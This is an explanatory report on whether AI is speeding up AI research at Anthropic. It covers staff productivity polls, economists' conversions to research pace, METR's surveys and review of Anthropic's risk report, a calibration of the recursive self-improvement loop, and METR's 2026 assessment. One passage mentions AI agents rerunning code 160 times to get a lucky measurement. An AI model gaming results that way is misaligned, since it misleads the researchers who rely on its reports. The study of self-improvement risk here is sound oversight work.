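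Anthropic argued that even if the fourfold figure was right, progress would not be four times as fast. In its card, it gave compute as one reason, since promising ideas have to be shown to work at scale, which takes chips, but it said little about how much compute contributes. Anthropic combined the poll with its own estimate of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output and got an overall multiplier below 2, but didn't publish a more exact number. Doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity uplift of about 40 times, roughly ten times what Anthropic observed.

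Anthropic didn't publish its formula either, and more than one would fit its claim. If each 1% of extra output from researchers always speeds up progress by the same percentage, that percentage must be about 0.19 for a fortyfold uplift to double the pace. A fourfold uplift then makes progress 1.3 times as fast. Davidson's formula with equal weights also fits if ρ is about −0.96. A fourfold uplift then makes progress 1.6 times as fast, but no amount of extra labour could make it much more than twice as fast. So Anthropic may believe that labour has a small weight, or that scarce compute tightly limits how much extra labour can speed up progress.

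### Why the trend bends by 1.86 or by 4.28

Anthropic looked for acceleration directly by measuring its models on AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fitted one straight line to the earlier models' scores and another to the later models', then divided the later slope by the earlier one. If the break between the lines is at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. If it is at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28.

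In both versions, the index rises by about 11 points between the break and Mythos Preview at the fitted rates. But Opus 4.5 came out about four and a half months before Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.6 only two months before, so in the second version a similar gain takes less than half the time.

Anthropic counts only models that beat its previous best score, which leaves few points to fit. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score and announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the model a month later with the same score, the slope ratio would have been about 2.9. With the break at Opus 4.5, the same delay would have lowered the ratio only from 1.86 to about 1.5. The score is also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well, and Anthropic warned that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could change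 it.

Anthropic did not think AI had caused the jump. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, who said the models available at the time had not helped them significantly. These interviews are Anthropic's most direct evidence, but the details are secret, so outsiders mostly have to take it on trust. Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, and that in some cases the model had carried out an approach a person had specified.

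Later models didn't clearly continue the faster trend. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was almost exactly on the old trend line. It was a less capable model, so its result doesn't negate Mythos Preview's jump, but it fits the suggestion that Mythos Preview was ahead because of an unusually large increase in training compute. In June, Anthropic wrote that the research capabilities of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, were on the expected trend.

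The fourfold uplift is how staff rated Mythos Preview, but the 1.86-fold acceleration came from work done before they had it, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of scarce compute.

### Greenblatt's conversion from labour to progress

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a true fourfold increase in productivity was very unlikely. He first objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what "productivity" meant. It could mean that AI helps the company as much as if all its staff did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings, which Greenblatt calls serial labour acceleration. Having four times as many staff would help much less. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. That claim is weaker still,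 because people with AI take on tasks that AI does quickly.

Greenblatt converts serial labour acceleration, L, and growth in experiment compute, C, into the pace of research:

$$\text{pace of research} = L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

This is Davidson's formula with a σ of 1 and slightly more weight on labour. With the same chips, an L of 4 makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs, which don't automatically speed up when research does. Overall AI progress would therefore be about 1.75 times as fast. For it to be twice as fast, L would have to be 5.3.

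He is unsure of the exponents and finds a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies his method across that range, setting the compute exponent so that the two sum to 1. The 1.55 is his rough guess at the true uplift from Mythos Preview.

| Exponent on labour | Progress if uplift is 1.55 | Progress if uplift is 4 | Uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
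| 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

Even with the lowest exponent, the required uplift is only about half the fortyfold that Anthropic thought necessary. Greenblatt says it would be about eightfold under a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He suspects that Anthropic either uses a much more pessimistic model than the public ones or doesn't take its own poll literally.

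With his preferred exponents, a real fourfold uplift would have put Anthropic close to the doubling it said was far away. He thinks it more likely that staff overestimated the uplift. As he understands it, Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in detail also put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4.

The argument is weaker at the low end of his range. If the exponent is 0.3, a fourfold uplift makes progress only 1.3 times as fast, which Anthropic could easily accept. The AECI trend doesn't rule out a fourfold uplift, since even the smaller measured acceleration, 1.86, is above 1.75. The evidence against a fourfold uplift is Anthropic's claim that people caused that acceleration, plus what Greenblatt has heard from employees.

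Greenblatt also rejects one of Anthropic's reassurances. Anthropic had argued that even if AI caused the bend in the trend, earlier models would be responsible. Greenblatt answers that if weaker models sped up progress that much, Mythos Preview should speed it up more.

### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026, Kwa estimated the same quantity as Greenblatt, the serial speedup of a researcher's whole job, and got a higher number. He based his estimate on the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic, not on people's reports of their own productivity. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, AI helps only with coding, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other work is 1, then an eightfold rise in code implies a speedup of the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

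Kwa then let σ vary. If β is the share of time that coding took before AI, g is how many times faster people now code and U is the overall uplift, then a researcher who divides time in the most productive way satisfies

$$U = \left(\beta g^{\sigma-1} + 1 - \beta\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

and produces g^σ / U^(σ−1) times as much code. Setting that equal to 8 gives these results.

| σ between coding and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Overall uplift |
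|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes whether coding and other work are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, researchers shift time from coding to other work, so they produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast. If they are substitutes, researchers code nearly all day, so a smaller speedup is enough. This stability is partly luck, because the result is least sensitive to σ when code output has grown about 7.4-fold, which is close to the eightfold increase here.

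The estimate is much more sensitive to how much of their time researchers used to spend coding. Kwa assumed half, but admits he doesn't know. The simple version gives an uplift of exactly 2 if they spent a third of their time coding, and 1.7 if they spent a quarter.

The larger assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI speeds up unimportant code far more than important code, Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also makes code wordier, the estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1, based on METR's trial in early 2025, in which developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the growth, because code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level after AI was already writing most of it.

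Researchers may also write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. Such code adds to the count but contributes little to research. Epoch AI similarly argues that, for the Codex code repository, the time people would have needed to write the same code by hand is an upper bound on the time AI saved, because without AI they would have built less or something different. Some researchers may also enjoy coding with AI and do too much of it.

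After these adjustments, Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5. Others at METR disagreed. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, found a twofold uplift plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one measure. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase in code output is closer to 2.5-fold. In Kwa's simple version, that increase gives an uplift of 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess. Anthropic could narrow this disagreement by checking how much of its new code is used.

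Both estimates are consistent with Anthropic's claim that overall progress is less than twice as fast. By Greenblatt's conversion, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast and AI progress about 1.5 times as fast. Kwa still finds this alarming because companies are also adding chips. If experiment compute grew eightfold in two years while the uplift reached 3.5, research would be about five times as fast, although AI labour alone would only have doubled its speed.

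### How staff surveys can err in either direction

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed when they reported a fourfold uplift, and the same ratio applied to them, they would be producing 1.9 to 2.7 times as much value.

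Even the value figures may be too high. METR examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in METR's 2025 trial had overestimated their gains from AI by 40 percentage points.

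But a staff survey can also make a model look less capable than it is. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) criticized one such survey. In the risk report, from February, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Because the model had passed most of the automated tests, Anthropic relied mainly on the survey, which covered 16 employees. The key question was whether, with modest improvements to the software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

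The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that it was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic contacted the five employees whose answers implied more risk to clarify what they meant, then reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

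METR's more basic objection to the argument was that even if AI can't replace researchers, it might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction, which could speed up progress enormously. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but METR published it without redactions.

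The informal productivity survey at Anthropic therefore probably produced figures that were too high, while the replacement survey probably understated what the model could do.

### How scarce compute and inflated answers produce the same gap

If Greenblatt is right that the uplift is 1.55 and the exponent on labour is 0.55, research is 1.27 times as fast and AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. A true fourfold uplift would give the same result if the exponent on labour were only 0.17. The same speedup could therefore mean either that staff have overestimated their productivity, or that they are right but research depends so heavily on experiment compute that their productivity hardly matters.

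The difference becomes important as models improve. If the true uplift grew tenfold, AI progress would be 3.3 times as fast in the first case and 1.6 times as fast in the second. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly twelvefold uplift later in the year, but we can't tell from a higher poll result which case we are in.

Changing the supply of chips would affect the two cases differently. Doubling a company's experiment compute, with the same staff and models, would speed up research by a factor of 1.37 in the first case and 1.77 in the second. The randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues propose would measure this effect without relying on people's opinions of their own productivity.

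Measuring the uplift is harder. METR (2026) ran a randomised trial of work with and without AI, and found that developers increasingly refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. In addition, 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore misses many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, so its estimate is probably too low.

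METR suggests asking managers about the value of their teams' work instead. It also suggests that any future survey about what AI access is worth to people should actually take that access away from some of them for a month. It recommends that Anthropic track algorithmic efficiency and its spending on each input to research. Those records would help most alongside a measure of how long experiments wait for chips. If AI makes researchers much more productive and compute is the limit, the wait should grow as models improve. The cause of a longer wait would still need checking, because agents can also fill the queue by running the same code 160 times to get a lucky measurement.

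## A calibration of the self-improvement loop

Greenblatt and Anthropic estimated how much faster AI progress goes when a given model makes researchers a given amount more productive, which is a one-time effect. But faster progress also brings better models sooner, and those could speed up research again, even if nobody adds people or chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close AI companies are to such a loop. Two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that METR wants to know whether capabilities will accelerate because its risk assessments depend partly on how capable future systems will be. Their rough answer is that the loop is a little over half as strong as it would have to be to keep progress accelerating on its own.

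### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The calculation uses elasticities. The elasticity of an output to an input is the percentage by which the output rises when that input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. This differs from the elasticity of substitution, σ, which determines how that percentage changes as one input outgrows the other.

Write A for algorithmic efficiency and Ȧ for the speed at which it improves. If 1% better algorithms raise Ȧ by more than 1%, the growth rate Ȧ/A rises as algorithms improve, and acceleration sustains itself. Better algorithms affect Ȧ in two ways. They leave fewer easy discoveries, and they raise AI capability C, which adds to research effort R. Together, the two effects have to come to more than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange this condition into a product of three terms, in which, for example, ε with the subscripts R and C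 is the elasticity of research effort to capability:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}}_{\text{return to research}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{R,C}}_{\text{research response}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon_{C,A}}_{\text{capability response}} > 1$$

When algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return to research equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort.

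Suppose research effort has tripled every year, which was just enough to keep algorithms improving steadily as ideas got harder to find. If companies stop adding people and chips, AI has to supply the whole tripling to maintain that pace. The product exceeds 1 if a year of improvements in algorithms makes AI systems capable enough to more than triple research effort.

### Where the three numbers come from

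Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1. They use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They measure growth in research effort as an average of the growth in staff, experiment compute and inference compute, weighted by what companies spend on each. Outsiders don't know these weights, but staff and experiment compute both grow roughly threefold a year, so research effort does too as long as inference for research is a small expense. OpenAI's hundredfold rise in the share of research compute used for internal coding suggests that research effort now grows faster than threefold a year.

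The capability response is about 6.5. It comes from a regression of models' ECI scores on the logarithm of their training compute. Using it here assumes that better algorithms raise capability exactly as more training compute would. On that assumption, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 ECI points. The 6.5 depends on measuring capability in ECI points, but the product doesn't.

With these two values, the research response must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

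To estimate the actual research response, Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold productivity uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. They assume that AI gave no clear uplift in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product

$$1 \times 0.09 \times 6.5 \approx 0.6$$

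By these figures, a year of algorithmic improvements would multiply research effort by 1.9, short of the threefold increase needed to reach the threshold. Over the same 16 points, the uplift would need to have been about twelvefold. Anthropic's staff later reported roughly that uplift to METR, but for a newer and presumably more capable model, which would spread the gain over more points.

### Why the research response is the weakest number

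Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. The uplift also measures people's productivity, which is only part of research effort. If cognitive labour and experiment compute have equal weights and σ is 1, a fourfold uplift only doubles research effort, and the product falls to about 0.3. With Kwa's uplift of 2.5, it falls to about 0.2. The sources also cover different models, since staff were rating Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

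Another problem is that 0.09 may be too low for the present. It is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to grow as models improve. If the uplift had doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last 4, the average would be the same, but the latest response would be 0.17, above the threshold.

They also suggest a way to estimate the research response without asking anyone about productivity. If companies spend their money efficiently, an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. The research response is then

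$$\varepsilon_{R,C} = \gamma\,S_K$$

where S_K is the share of research spending that goes to inference and γ describes how many additional AI researchers one ECI point is worth. Estimates from 2023 imply a γ between 0.15 and 0.3. If inference takes a tenth of research spending, the research response is only 0.015 to 0.03, and the product is 0.1 to 0.2. At the higher γ, inference would have to take about half of all research spending to reach the threshold. At the lower one, even spending everything on inference wouldn't quite be enough.

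No company has published its share, and the estimate of γ combines two studies with different tasks and models. The estimate also assumes that enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli criticises such assumptions, which imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

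A randomised trial could avoid relying on the polls and the guess about γ. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much the two groups achieve.

The return to research is also less certain than a value of 1 suggests. The table shows how the result changes with the growth of algorithmic efficiency, assuming research effort triples each year and the other estimates stay the same.

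| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research response needed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 0.07 | 1.2 |

The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that covers all of training, and it would mean the loop was already self-sustaining. But it doesn't fit well with a capability response of 6.5. Together, a tenfold yearly improvement in algorithms and the historical four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute would raise ECI scores by about 24 points a year, but Claude took more than a year to gain 16. If algorithms do improve that fast, each improvement must add fewer ECI points, which brings the product back below 1.

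Gundlach and colleagues found the 1.5-fold rate for small models. It may be closer to what researchers could achieve with fixed training compute, since much of the faster progress at the frontier came from methods that work better at larger scales. At that rate, each ECI point would have to add over 40% to research effort.

### How a loop can start and then fade

Experiment compute affects the calibration mainly through the research response. If compute complements cognitive labour, each increase in AI labour helps less than the one before, and the product falls. Cunningham and colleagues consider the value of σ unsettled because *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives one estimate above 1 and one below.

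Suppose each additional ECI point multiplies a company's cognitive labour by about 1.5, and Davidson's formula gives labour and experiment compute equal weights. The product then starts at 1.3, so the loop sustains itself. The table shows how the product changes as AI labour grows while the stock of chips stays fixed.

| Cognitive labour relative to the start | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
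| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.16 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.01 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

If ρ is −0.4, the loop falls below the threshold once labour has grown a little more than threefold, which takes only three ECI points. Progress would still be faster than at the start, but it would begin to slow down. New chips would strengthen the loop again, and so would better algorithms if, as Davidson argues, they made experiments need less compute.

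A loop can also fade because AI improves only some of the algorithms. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ever more efficient. By Amdahl's law, total efficiency can then at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

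Returns can also fall because an AI runs out of good ideas, which probably happened in METR's expenditure horizon study. The study compared what an AI agent spent on the NanoGPT speedrun, including the cost of chips, with what people need for the same improvement. Human contributors need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% speedup, according to interviews with them. The agent found its early improvements cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Experiments on this task are very cheap, so a lack of chips is unlikely to explain the slowdown, although this was only one run on one task. More chips wouldn't strengthen a self-improvement loop that fades because the AI has run out of ideas.

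### When only some capabilities accelerate

A product above 1 would mean accelerating progress only in the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms, because only those feed back into research. The broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy may not keep up. A company's AI systems could get better at optimising training code faster and faster, for example, while their ability to run a business improved no faster than before.

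Broad capabilities will also accelerate only if better algorithms keep helping them. Suppose 1% better algorithms raise the speed of further improvement by 1.2%, so that algorithmic progress accelerates. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency also makes the next percent of improvement about 19% less useful for broad capabilities, growth in those capabilities slows even though algorithmic progress is accelerating.

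A shortage of data could cause this. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why mathematics and coding are easier. An AI system can write many mathematics problems, keep the ones whose answers check out, and supply them as training data for its successor. Few other jobs have answers that are so easy to check. To learn those jobs quickly, AI would probably need new methods that learn from far fewer examples. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a narrow system might discover such a method while trying to do better on benchmarks, which would turn narrow progress into broad progress.

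The ECI leans towards programming and mathematics, so the calibration mostly concerns narrow capabilities. A higher product would be weaker evidence about dangers that depend on other skills.

### The loop through revenue

In practice, companies don't keep their number of chips fixed. Better AI earns revenue and attracts investors, and companies use the money to buy more chips for training, experiments and running AI researchers, which leads to better AI. This economic loop could relieve a compute shortage that would stop self-improvement through better algorithms alone.

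It could even sustain acceleration without better algorithms. By the paper's figures, each ECI point would have to raise a company's budget by about 15%, assuming training compute grows in proportion to the budget. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, though Anthropic is an outlier. At that rate, revenue would have grown by about 10% for each of the 16 points that Claude gained in under a year and a half. Some of that growth probably came from customers gradually adopting existing models rather than from improvements in the models. But companies get most of their money from investors, so their budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue.

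The loop looks much weaker for the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years.

The economic loop is also slower. A company can start using a better algorithm as soon as its researchers have tested it, but it has to wait for chips, power and buildings. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The slower loop limits how extreme an acceleration can get. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capabilities can't grow towards infinity in a finite time unless the time per trip round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero, though they could still grow faster than exponentially.

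Growth in compute also makes a measured acceleration harder to interpret. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions the objection that the company's spending on compute seems to have grown even faster. An acceleration that needs ever more chips isn't self-sustaining in the calibration's sense.

### Two arguments that the loop is weaker

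Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.6 implies that it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Naam bases his chart of the loop on their model, so the estimates differ mainly in the numbers used. His range corresponds to a product of 0.1 to 0.2, which matches the result of the spending method if inference takes a tenth of research spending. It is also close to the result for Kwa's uplift with equal weights. Naam's estimate is therefore at least as plausible as 0.6, which requires taking the fourfold uplift literally and treating it as a fourfold increase in research effort. He admits he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

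In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam adds that large numbers of AI agents are good at solving many problems quickly but much worse at solving harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems shrink very fast as the number of agents grows, and may stop. If research works the same way, a company that could run a million AI researchers would gain far less than their number suggests, even with plenty of chips for experiments. Naam found less experimental data than he wanted.

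History is a poor guide to this problem because no company has ever had a million researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that the usual models of the loop are based on whether algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. If there is a limit to how well researchers can work in parallel, the result also depends on how quickly better technology raises that limit.

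Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, makes a less mathematical case in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He accepts that AI models will become central to building their successors. But a runaway loop also needs each generation to bring larger improvements than the last, without growing friction, and Lambert expects friction to prevent this. He thinks adding compute and agents to a problem leads to more and more repetition.

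His main reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's loss on test data, but people don't always find a model with a lower loss more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together. Gundlach and colleagues' experiment with four components illustrates how hard that is, since together they saved far less compute than expected from their separate results. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance.

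In the calibration's terms, Lambert expects the research response to fall as companies add more agents, though he doesn't put a number on this. The calibration also allows for a rise, because Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to increase as models improve. Both could happen if better models contribute more to research but each additional copy of a model contributes less.

### A model without experiments

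An explosion is more plausible in Tadepalli's model, which separates the capability of AI systems, meaning the share of research tasks they can do, from their efficiency, meaning how much research they do per chip. Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion to occur. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit the pace of research. The company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks if only capability improves.

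Tadepalli calculates one return for capability and one for efficiency, each of which must exceed 1. He estimates 3.45 for capability, using the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and 1.07 for efficiency. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew values at random from the plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of cases. Whether one occurs depends most on how fast efficiency improves. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest improvement and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

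This doesn't contradict a product of 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly research responds to better AI now, while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli calculates what would happen in the long run, as AI takes over almost all research tasks and the loop gets stronger.

But his model includes only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out experiment compute and training compute, so the 49% doesn't account for a shortage of chips for experiments. The estimated efficiency return, 1.07, is only slightly above 1. If σ between AI labour and experiment compute is 1 and experiment compute has a weight of more than about 7%, a fixed supply of it would push the return below 1, unless better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need.

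## METR's assessment of Anthropic in late 2026

Outside estimates of the self-improvement loop depend on figures that AI companies keep secret, such as how fast their algorithms improve and how much they spend on running AI researchers. Anthropic let METR see many of its figures between August and October 2026. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. METR also reported no sign of a compute shortage that would stop progress within a year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for these findings.

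According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, METR considered a marked acceleration in AI progress surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute. Other inputs would therefore probably have to grow a great deal to produce such an acceleration.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

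METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of the data it saw, which covers benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, training compute, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents over time. Cunningham and colleagues had to guess some of these numbers for their calibration. The summary has no separate entry for experiment compute, but Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data, which may have included such figures. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive,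 and the interviews excluded some topics.

METR worked from records and interviews. Markus Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It therefore couldn't check Anthropic's benchmark scores by running the tests itself.

METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public from the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it, which they did. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but couldn't describe.

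Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR writes that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to combine it, so publishing everything might not have settled the question. But it would have let other researchers try to weigh the evidence themselves, instead of having to trust METR's judgement on the points where METR was least certain.

METR also disclosed some problems with the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future.

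### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR's main public evidence is the growth of AECI, Anthropic's own capability index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that.

Anthropic's April measurement of its own acceleration depended heavily on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR had more recent models to work with. Anthropic finished training three unreleased ones between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Their scores make a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a one-time jump. They also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which Infobae reports did not include these models.

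Models that a company never releases have no launch date, so METR needed another way to date them. According to Brinsa, it used the day most Anthropic employees got access to a model. If METR had used public launch dates for older models and internal access dates for newer ones, the gap between them would have looked shorter than it was.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and what to assume about the difficulty of the tasks. If the hardest tasks are assumed to vary widely in difficulty, new models get more points for solving them than if the tasks are assumed to be about equally hard. Different assumptions gave accelerations between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. The data are therefore compatible with almost no acceleration, although most of METR's team didn't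 believe the acceleration was that small.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) counts the lower figure among the assessment's important limitations.

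METR's overall judgement of about 2 also draws on the redacted evidence. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, and the team wasn't unanimous. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. METR was less sure how much faster Anthropic's models were improving at work that is harder to define.

The acceleration could be smaller than METR thinks if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. For example, if the normal rate was a quarter higher than the one METR measured, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. METR also worried that it had given too little weight to causes other than AI and to AECI's emphasis on tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic's models now solve most of the tasks in many of the benchmarks, which leaves fewer tasks that can be used to distinguish the newest models.

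But METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and an average over the year would partly hide that. Progress may speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks. AECI has also sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR calls the attribution substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

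Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. One person METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez argues that a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

That argument applies better to a breakthrough than to hiring. Researchers keep working after the year they join, so a larger staff could sustain faster progress until ideas became harder to find. METR had headcount data and could check whether staff had grown unusually fast, but outsiders can't use those data to repeat the check.

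METR was much more confident about training compute, ruling out that its growth had sped up enough to cause the acceleration. Rodriguez describes this as ruling out "more computing power", which is too broad, because training compute could still have produced much of Anthropic's progress, both before and after October 2025.

The distinction also helps answer the objection, mentioned in *Iron Makes Iron*, that Anthropic's spending on compute grew even faster than its progress. Anthropic can spend more on chips without training larger models, because it also needs them to serve customers, run AI agents and carry out experiments. If experiment compute grew faster than before, it could explain some of the acceleration even though training compute didn't. METR's statement about training compute doesn't rule this out, but if METR is right in its guess that AI caused most of the acceleration, experiment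 compute could explain only a limited part.

Anthropic staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people. AI systems couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, although researchers described "signs of life". People therefore still made most of the important choices about which experiments to run, so the weaknesses in judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found in AI agents would have held Anthropic back less than they would a fully automated laboratory.

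### A twelvefold uplift by emoji

In October, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold uplift, double what they had claimed with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. They voted by adding emoji to a Slack message, and METR gave the result very little weight.

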